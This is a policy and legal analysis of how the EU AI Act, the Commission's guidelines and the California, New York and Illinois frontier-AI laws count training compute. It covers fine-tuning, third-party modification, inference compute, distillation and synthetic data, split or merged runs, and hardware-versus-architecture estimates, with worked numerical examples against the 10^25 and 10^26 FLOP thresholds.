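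The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", which, according to an explanatory recital, includes compute used for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a broader general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. Erben and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar approach, in which compute counts by default and regulators list the exceptions.

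The Commission exempts some of the compute that supports reinforcement learning. A provider need not count compute used to train a separate reward model, which grades the main model's attempts at a task, or compute used purely for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The guidelines do not mention the attempts themselves. But the Commission does count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the provider discards, and reinforcement learning attempts are very similar to such data.

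In its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, before or after release, and it expects providers to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. If a provider releases a model below 10^25 FLOP and finishes training it afterwards, the Commission would therefore evidently count the later training too, although the words "prior to deployment" might seem to exclude it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

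All these laws count safety training too, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests also changes its parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos consider this undesirable. Writing about the executive order, they proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derived the figure from a published scaling law. To be 95% confident that a model has really improved, they wanted to see its loss fall by about 2%, and with an exponent of 0.15 that takes

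0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.05, the value used earlier for the loss from giving up compute, the same calculation gives about 50%. The proposal would also create a second threshold inside the first. A developer could pre-train with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune with 1.4 × 10^25, and have no duties at a total of 1.13 × 10^26. Small amounts of fine-tuning also sometimes matter a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The states' simpler rule of counting everything seems better for a developer's own models, because the developer already has the records.

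### When another company does the modifying

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, often an open model whose parameters anyone can download. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Regulating everyone who makes a small change would be impractical, but if none of them were regulated, a model's total training compute could rise well past a threshold as the model passed from one company to another.

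In the EU, a developer that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number of FLOP would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP had this weakness, since it was 30% of the training compute of a 10^26 FLOP model but only 6% for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model.

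A modifier often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't reasonably estimate the figure either, the Commission replaces it with the relevant legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for any other general-purpose model. These limits can be far stricter than the normal rule, which sets the limit at a third of the original's actual training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the normal limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the fallback, so a modifier has good reason to estimate the figure if it can.

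A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold on a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for the new version, including notification. If the new version has no systemic risk, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the changes it made. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the threshold, and described it as mainly forward-looking.

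The Commission does not say in its guidelines whether several modifications count together. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, modifies it with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and later modifies it again with the same amount. Each modification is 30% of the original compute, but together they come to 60%. The Commission uses the singular "the modification", which helps a company that wants to treat them separately. The company could also argue that the second modification should be measured against the new total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it 23%.

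However, adding the modifications together is the better reading when one company is working on one model, because it fits the rule's purpose. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the fraction is only an indicator of that. The Commission set the limit at a third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, and the change is no smaller if the company pauses halfway. Adding the modifications together is much harder to defend when two unrelated companies each add 30%, since the second may not know what the first did. But if they are counted separately, the final model could contain 60% more training than the original without anyone becoming its provider.

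Hiring another company to do the work does not help a provider avoid a threshold, because the Commission counts development "on behalf of the provider" as the provider's own. It is less clear who counts as the provider when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, since the customer chooses the data while the original company keeps the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the parameters may be an important factor.

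The American states have no one-third rule. Suppose company A releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The original run and the modification total 1.1 × 10^26, so B's version appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much by itself. On the most natural reading, B's version is therefore a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to report on it.

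Illinois's definition of a frontier developer omits the words about what the person has used. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications include the compute from the original run. B could therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois. On the same reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 could be one too, which the legislature may not have intended. B's lawyers would reply that "using" refers to the compute that B itself used. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

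The table applies these rules to five cases. T is the threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk in Europe and 10^26 FLOP for a frontier model in the states.

| Who trains the model | EU guidelines | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone: 0.9T, then 0.2T | A has systemic-risk duties | A is a frontier developer | A is a frontier developer |
| A: 0.9T; B adds 0.2T | B's share is 22%, so B is not a provider | Neither is a frontier developer | B may be |
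| A: 0.7T; B adds 0.4T | B's share is 57%, so B is a provider; the total of 1.1T implies systemic risk | Neither is a frontier developer | B may be |
| A: 2T; B adds 0.2T | A has duties; B's share is 10%, so B is not a provider | A is a frontier developer; B is not | A is; B may be |
| A: 2T; B adds 1.1T | Both have systemic-risk duties | Both are frontier developers | Both are frontier developers |

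In the third case, the European result relies on the instruction that providers include the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build into a model. The second case shows the remaining gap in Europe, where another company can raise a model's total compute from just under 10^25 FLOP to almost 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP before anyone has to notify the Commission.

When A is already a frontier developer, B's changes may also affect A's duties. *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model, and notes that the original developer may not know about the change. The statute ties the report to "deploying" a modified version, and A does not deploy B's version, so A probably has no such duty. An amendment could settle both this and the question of whose compute counts. California's Department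 of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

### Compute spent at the time of use

Developers can also improve a finished model's performance without changing its parameters. They can have it do more computation on each request, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by producing a hundred answers from which a program selects the best. They also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, check its work and take many steps towards a goal.

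Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, they estimate that it can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less, but only with 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request. These estimates rest largely on research from before reasoning models became common, so the ratios may have changed since.

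Almost none of this compute counts toward the legal totals, because the European recital covers work done before deployment and the American definitions cover compute used to train the model. Compute used to generate a solution during reinforcement learning probably counts, but compute used to generate the same solution for a customer does not.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue for counting inference compute, the compute used to run a model, because equally capable systems should face equal duties however they became capable. Otherwise, a developer could train a smaller model and make up the difference by using more compute to run it. They propose converting unusually high inference compute into its training equivalent. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model, well above the European threshold.

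The main difficulty is that compute per request varies for the same model. It might answer one question in a second and work on another for a day, and often the customer chooses how much compute to use or builds the scaffolding. The developer could not know before training whether the model would cross the threshold, and knowing this early is one of the main reasons for using compute as a measure. The amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute also differs from task to task. Adding up all use across all customers would be easier, but it would measure a model's popularity more than its capability. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that, because the possible savings in training compute are so large in mathematics and programming, regulators might have to watch hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and even more above 10^22.

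They also doubt this would be an attractive way to avoid a threshold, because the extra compute makes every request more expensive. In one mathematics test they cite, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. At that rate, a company that halved its training compute would need about 2.7 times as many attempts to make up for it. With millions of customers, it would pay for the extra attempts every day but save on training only once.

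That objection is weaker for a model with few users. A company that keeps a model for its own research might spend thousands of dollars of compute on a single problem, and a training count would not show what the model could then do. Testing such a model at the highest level of compute the company uses is more informative than any conversion formula. The European Commission can consider capabilities when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP, provided the model is on the EU market. In the three states, a model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside the frontier rules no matter how long it runs on each problem.

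## Synthetic data and distillation in the compute count

Companies also run AI models to produce training data for other models. A large "teacher" model writes text or supplies probabilities, and a smaller "student" learns from them, so the student benefits from compute that went into the teacher. A law can count only the compute used to train the student, or add the compute used to run the teacher, or add the compute used to train the teacher as well. For the same student, the largest of these totals can be more than thirty times the smallest.

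### How a teacher's compute reaches a student

The simplest route is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by an AI model. This model, the teacher, might write solutions to mathematics problems or rewrite web pages as clear explanations. The developer discards the poor results and trains a second model, the student, on the rest, just as it would on text written by people. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can belong to another company.

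Distillation in its original, narrower sense also uses the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next, whereas a teacher can show how likely it considered every token in its vocabulary. After "The meeting is on", it might give 30% to "Monday", 25% to "Tuesday" and smaller shares to the other days, which is far more informative than the one word that happened to follow. For each token, the student's training minimises

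−Σ q(v) ln p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, q(v) is the teacher's probability for it and p(v) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Many developers now also use "distillation" for training on a teacher's text alone, so a law that treats distillation and synthetic data differently has to say where one ends and the other begins.

Erben and colleagues identify three compute costs in synthetic data: training the teacher, running it to generate the data, and training the student on the result. Human-written text has only the last of these. At about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, a teacher with N_t parameters that generates G tokens, and a student with N_s parameters that trains on D tokens in total, give the ratio

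generation compute ÷ student's training compute ≈ (N_t/N_s) × (G/D) ÷ 3

When a teacher model ten times the student's size generates a quarter of the student's training tokens, generating them takes about 83% as much compute as training the student. If the teacher generates all the tokens, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. The ratio can be much higher. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, so it was in effect its own teacher. According to Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it.

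### How much capability carries over

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer reusing an existing model can match its capabilities with up to about ten times less compute. Their evidence varies widely. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At the other extreme, researchers used 50 times less compute to distill a small model, MiniMA, from a version of Llama 2. Several other examples in the paper measure model size instead. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. A smaller model saves compute in proportion to its size only if it trains on the same number of tokens, and it may also be less capable. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

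They also cite reinforcement learning experiments in which a new program learns from an older one. One such program needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match a program trained from scratch. In other work, reusing earlier training cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the older program, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. If language models behave similarly, a teacher model is more useful for catching up with the frontier than for moving beyond it.

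DeepSeek published a more direct comparison in January 2025. It took a model with 32 billion parameters from another Chinese developer and trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, without those examples, the model scored 47%.

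The student therefore gained most of the teacher's ability in mathematics, but its own pre-training had already taken a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, about as much as R1's. Distillation took little compute to add a skill to a model that already had broad knowledge. This result doesn't show that a developer can skip most of the pre-training.

Erben and colleagues cite a similar result for much smaller models. Synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones when reasoning across different subjects. A student can be close to its teacher on one dangerous skill but well behind it in general, and a single compute total can't reflect both.

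### One student under three counts

Suppose a company trains a student model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens. A teacher model with 10^12 active parameters generated 2.5 × 10^12 of those tokens, and training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Compute added | Running total | Thresholds crossed | Where this count applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois, on the most natural reading |
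| Plus running the teacher | 2 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 (EU) | EU guidelines |
| Plus training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.11 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 and 10^26 | None of these laws |

The largest total would be a poor measure of the student's capabilities. If a company used the same teacher for a hundred students, the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP would count toward each of them, including one small enough to run on a phone. But the smallest total leaves out the teacher's compute, even though the teacher probably made the student better.

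### What the EU counts

The EU AI Act's recital on cumulative compute mentions "synthetic data generation". The European Commission's guidelines therefore tell providers to count the compute used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

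This rule can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the company in the example keeps only 10^12 of the teacher's 2.5 × 10^12 tokens and replaces the rest with human-written text. If it counted only the tokens it kept, its total would be 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the total is still 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission leaves out failed data-generation experiments whose results the provider discards, because only the staff learn anything from them. But the difference between a failed experiment and a rejected sample isn't always clear. If a company tries ten ways of prompting the teacher and keeps the data from one, it could describe the other nine as failed experiments or as the rejected 90% of one effort. The better description probably depends on whether the company was still looking for a method or already selecting data for the student.

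The exemption for publicly accessible data makes a larger difference. If the 2.5 × 10^12 tokens in the example were public, the provider would leave out the 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate them, and the total would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.6 × 10^25, even though the student model would be identical. The Commission's reason is that a provider may be unable to distinguish synthetic data from other public data. This is convincing for text collected from the web, but much less so for data the provider generated and published itself, since it would have the records. The guidelines do not separate these cases or say when the data must become public. Publication does at least let outsiders inspect the data, and the provider gives its rivals an asset they can use.

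The Commission also exempts the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. It does not specifically mention the compute used to run a teacher that supplies probabilities instead of text, but this probably counts, because the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the teacher in the example supplied probabilities for all 10^13 tokens, running it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 2.6 × 10^25.

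Some developers make a student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining what remains. The Commission's rules conflict here, because they exempt the training of a distillation teacher but count the compute behind any existing parameters that a provider builds into a model. The rule on parameters seems the better fit, because the student contains part of the teacher. The student's total would then include the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

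Erben and colleagues had suggested a different division, based on whether other models could reuse the data. They would leave out ordinary synthetic text, which a developer can store and use again, but count the compute for running a teacher that supplies probabilities. The student in the example would then have a total of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP if it learned from the teacher's text and 2.6 × 10^25 if it learned from probabilities for every token. They acknowledge that leaving out synthetic text is hard to reconcile with the recital. A developer can also store a fixed teacher's probabilities and use them to train several students, so reusability doesn't separate the two methods as clearly as their proposal assumes.

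### What the American states count

California's SB 53 does not cover the student in the example. A student trained from scratch is a new model, not a modification of "a preceding foundation model", so the teacher's training compute does not count toward its total. If the company instead made the student by pruning the teacher, the retraining would probably count as a material modification, and the student would be a frontier model.

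SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate training data counts. In this example it makes no difference, because 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about a tenth of the threshold. It would matter for a student model whose training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and whose data took another 2 × 10^25 to generate. An official could argue that generating the data was part of the original training run. The developer would reply that preparing a dataset comes before training, and that the legislature could have mentioned synthetic data, as the EU did.

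New York originally went further by including a tier for models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of at least $5 million. The RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it, defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

At the price used earlier, $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the student in the example costs $6 million to train. The original clause would have covered it at only 6% of the compute threshold, as long as its capabilities were close enough to the teacher's, but the legislature didn't say how close. A student that scores 72.6% where its teacher scores 79.8% seems similar, but a lawyer could find other tests on which the gap is wider. Falling prices would also have weakened the clause. If compute per dollar rises 49% a year, then a year later the same student costs about $4 million and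 is no longer covered.

The March 2026 amendments removed the clause before it took effect, so the student model is also outside New York's frontier rules. Illinois has no distillation clause either.

### Teachers that never leave the company

A company may never release the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model and suggest that a company could keep it above the threshold while selling only a student below it. They note that this strategy depends on how thoroughly regulators check models used only internally.

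In California, training the teacher creates duties even if the company never intends to sell it. The company must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher. If it is a large frontier developer, its safety framework must also cover the teacher, and so must the summaries it sends the state of any assessments of the risks from internal use. Internal use surely includes generating data for another model. The main duty that doesn't apply is the transparency report, because the company never deploys the teacher and the student isn't a frontier model.

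Much the same is true in New York and Illinois, where a large developer also needs a disclosure statement to develop the teacher model in the state, whether or not it plans to release it.

The European position is less certain. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) sets out the relevant provisions. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market". This means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On these provisions alone, a company that never supplies the teacher model to anyone has no duties for it.

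A recital complicates this by exempting a company's own model only if the company uses it purely for internal work that is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect people's rights. A teacher model that generated a quarter of a commercial student model's training data is arguably essential to that product. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

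Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The Commission's guidelines also seem to support the narrower reading, because they call for notification when a provider trains a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". So a company that always meant to keep the teacher to itself probably doesn't have to notify the Commission, although the Commission could reasonably argue from the recital that it does. If the narrower reading is right, the company in the example must notify the Commission of the student, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but not of the teacher, which took eighteen times as much compute to train.

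A company is unlikely to train a teacher just to keep a student below a threshold. The teacher in the example would cost about $200 million, far more than the $1 million to $10 million in compliance costs estimated earlier. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that a developer that needs only one student and doesn't already have a teacher generally gets better results by using all the compute to train the student directly. Distillation is more attractive when the teacher already exists or can train many students. Companies also have other reasons to keep a large model internal, such as the expense of running it for millions of customers or a belief that it is unsafe to release, so an unreleased teacher is not by itself a sign of avoidance.

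### Two proposals for covering students

At the end of 2024, when neither Biden's executive order nor the AI Act itself addressed distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could train a student model as capable as one above the threshold while using much less compute than the threshold allowed. The Commission's guidelines have since closed part of this gap by counting the compute used to generate private data, but they still don't count the compute used to train the teacher.

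One of their proposals is to regulate every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student uses. This would cover the student in the example in both Europe and the American states, even if the company never released the teacher. It would also cover many harmless models. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and they expect the number of such developers to grow. New York's original clause was a version of this proposal with a minimum cost of $5 million, which would have spared most small teams. Setting the minimum in FLOP would have kept the clause's coverage from shrinking as compute became cheaper.

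Their alternative is to lower the threshold for student models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. With a tenfold saving, the thresholds for distilled models would be 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. At 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the student in the example would be above the European threshold but below the American one, unless the American count also included the compute used to generate the data.

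The problem with this proposal is its factor of ten, which is an estimate of the largest typical saving. If students need 60% less compute, as the distilled models did in the experiment, the saving is a factor of 2.5 and the American threshold for students should be 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator would also have to decide how much teacher-written text makes a model a student, since the same threshold could hardly apply to a model that learned from a teacher throughout and to one that trained on a few AI-written pages from the web.

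### Can a company trace generation compute?

The European rule is useful only if providers can work out how much compute went into their synthetic data. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that they can't and asks the Commission to drop the requirement. According to Microsoft's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the company's German subsidiary filed the paper and sent it to the economics ministry on June 23, 2025, less than four weeks before the Commission published its final guidelines.

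Microsoft objects that developers rarely use the whole of a synthetic dataset in the final training mix. It argues that the compute used to generate the dataset therefore has "no direct connection" to the data on which the model trains, and that isolating the compute behind the portions used is "technically infeasible".

Erben and colleagues, who have no product to defend, partly agree. One example may be the best of ten attempts or the best of a hundred, so the number of tokens in the final dataset is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it. A company may also generate data long before training a particular model, then use the same data for several models. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a public dataset that drew on 17 different models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute costs.

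The Commission kept the requirement. Its rule on discarded data answers much of the objection, because a provider that counts everything it generated doesn't need to trace which samples it kept. It can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of generated tokens by twice the teacher's active parameters, and a company that runs its own teacher should have both numbers. Microsoft's own paper calls compute a "readily trackable metric" compared with data volume, although it means training compute in general.

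The Commission also accepts estimates if the provider documents its assumptions and believes the figure is accurate to within 30%. That margin could cover some missing records, but not the omission of all generation compute in the example, where the provider would report 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure would be 83% higher. Erben and colleagues propose that providers also not have to track minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. Generation makes up about 45% of the total in the example, so the provider would still have to count it.

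According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, providers must disclose whether they used data generated by other AI models and identify those models, so they already need some record of where their synthetic data came from. The disclosure gives the AI Office a reason to ask how much compute was used to generate the data, but it doesn't include that figure.

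Microsoft's objection is stronger when a company uses only part of a dataset for reasons unrelated to quality. If the company generates 100 samples and picks ten at random, it didn't need the other 90 to find those ten, so the Commission's reason for counting all 100 doesn't apply. Counting a tenth of the compute would be fairer, but the guidelines don't mention this case.

The count is hardest to make when the teacher belongs to another company. The student's developer knows from its bill how many tokens it bought, but it may not know how many parameters the teacher has. Suppose the developer in the example can say only that the teacher has between 2 × 10^11 and 10^12 active parameters. Generating the data then took between 1 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student's total is between 0.7 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25. The developer's honest estimate could fall on either side of the European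 threshold, and only the teacher's owner could determine which side is correct.

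## Split training runs and the measurement of compute

Companies record compute by training run, but the legal thresholds apply to models, and one model can come out of several runs. Suppose a company trains two components with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one model. Each run is 40% below the American threshold of 10^26, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is 20% above it. Each run is already six times the European threshold of 10^25, so in Europe the choice between counting by run and counting by model matters only for components about a tenth of that size.

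Both sets of rules count compute by model. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's total "shall include" the original run and later modifications, which suggests that other compute could also count. The difficulty is deciding which work went into which model.

### Training resumed from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters that the developer saves partway through training. Developers save checkpoints often so that they can resume training when chips fail during a long run. They also train old checkpoints on new data months later.

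Under both the European guidelines and SB 53, compute from later training is added to that of the original run, so a pause does not reset the total. Two training periods of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each on the same model therefore total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Compute is harder to count when a training run branches. Suppose a company takes a checkpoint that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains three models from it, for programming, medicine and general conversation, using another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each. Each model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, but all three together took 1.5 × 10^25. The European Commission treats a provider's later training as work on the same model, so the three branches would count as one model above the threshold. But it also asks providers to count the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the medical training adds nothing to the programming branch.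 Counting each branch separately seems the better reading, because no single model is the product of all 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues warn that frequent updates are making it harder to tell new models from modified ones.

Treating an update as the same model can also delay a provider's duties. Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave this deadline after the 2026 amendments. The Commission applies the deadline throughout a model's life. A provider that released a model in June 2025 and resumed training it in 2026 could therefore argue that it has until 2027 to comply for the update too, while a provider that trained a similar model in a new run would have to comply at once.

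### Components trained separately and then merged

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their parameters, which usually works only if both were trained from the same earlier model. A developer can also combine separately trained components into a larger network and train the connections between them.

The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train all the parameters they combine, so combining two independently trained models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If the two models instead share 4 × 10^25 FLOP of early training and each then receives another 2 × 10^25, each still has a total of 6 × 10^25, but adding those totals counts the shared training twice. The company performed only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The guidelines do not discuss shared training, but a measure of the compute performed should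 include it only once.

SB 53 does not mention merging. A developer could argue that the two runs should be counted separately, because the statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular and averaging two sets of parameters takes almost no compute. An official could reply that the merged model would not exist without both runs. The official has the better argument, because the statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and both components are part of the merged model.

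Some services keep their models separate and send each question to the most suitable one. The Commission's rule on merging covers combined parameters, so it does not obviously apply to such a service, even if customers see a single product. SB 53 does not specify how closely components must be connected to count as one model.

### Failed and abandoned runs

A developer might train a model to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, notice that it stopped improving at 5 × 10^24, return to the checkpoint from that point, and finish with another 4.5 × 10^24. The training that led to the finished model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.15 × 10^25 in total, which is above the European threshold.

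The Commission exempts compute used for failed data-generation experiments and exploratory research, because this work informs researchers but does not contribute to the model's parameters. The guidelines do not mention discarded parts of the main run, but the same reasoning would exempt them, since nothing from them remains in the parameters. It would also exempt a run that the developer abandons before starting again from scratch.

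This reasoning is less convincing when a company trains five versions side by side and keeps the best. The four rejected versions served much the same purpose as rejected samples of synthetic data, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate those samples. The guidelines do not say which comparison applies.

SB 53 does not specify whether compute used in an abandoned training run counts toward a later model. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and stops at 3 × 10^25 never has a frontier model, but its plan seems to have made it a frontier developer from the start of the run until it stopped. It is unclear whether the company remains one afterward, but this matters little except for its employees' whistleblower protection.

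### Work divided between affiliates or suppliers

Dividing training between companies rarely changes the total compute counted under European rules. If two affiliates each train a component and a third merges them, the third must count the compute used for both. Contractors' work counts as the provider's own. For a consortium, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but it decides each case individually.

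SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no provision for combining their compute, and it defines a frontier developer by the compute a single "person" has used or intends to use. Renting chips doesn't complicate this, since the customer is the one using them. But if two affiliates each use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on parts of the same model, neither has used 10^26 by itself. Whether their compute is counted together matters in practice, because firms have split themselves to stay under tax thresholds.

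The parent company may have used the full amount of compute if it planned and paid for both parts. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would probably attribute the whole project to the parent, but the legislature could have removed the doubt by treating affiliates' compute the same way as their revenue.

### Two estimates of the same run

Once a developer knows which work to include, it has to estimate how much compute that work used. The European Commission describes two methods for doing this and allows others, while SB 53 does not prescribe a method.

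The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their theoretical peak. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

The architecture method starts from the model:

training compute = operations per token × number of tokens

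For a dense language model, this is the formula 6 × N × D. It needs no assumption about utilisation.

Suppose a company uses 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. The Commission puts the peak speed of this chip at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At full speed, the run would take

5,000 × (5.184 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate then depends on utilisation.

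| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute | Position relative to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 × 10^25 | Below |
| 35% | 0.90 × 10^25 | Below |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Above |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^25 | Above |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 | Above |

The estimate crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 39%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, so realistic assumptions can put the estimate on either side of the threshold.

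If the model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 6 × (10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) = 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just below the threshold and implies a utilisation of about 37.5%.

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. One example is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, its training compute is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but at 45% it would be 0.97 × 10^23 FLOP and fall slightly below the threshold.

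A developer with good records can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but the two methods may still give different results. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, raising the total from 6 to 8. In the example, the chips would then run at 50% of their peak speed and perform 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.96 × 10^25 without the repeated work. The Commission lets providers leave out the repeated work, so in Europe they can use the lower figure.

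SB 53 has no such exemption. If the company used ten times as many chips to train a model on ten times as many tokens, the two figures would be 0.96 × 10^26 and 1.28 × 10^26, one below the Californian threshold and one above it. The statute's plain wording, a quantity of "integer or floating-point operations", seems to support using the higher figure.

The peak speed used in an estimate must also match the number format that the developer used, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The token count must include repetitions. In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Counting the dataset only once would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

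### The 30% error margin

The European Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore believes the true total is between 0.63 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^25. Any reported figure between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 could belong to a model on either side of the threshold. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, a report can be up to 43% above the true total but only 23% below it.

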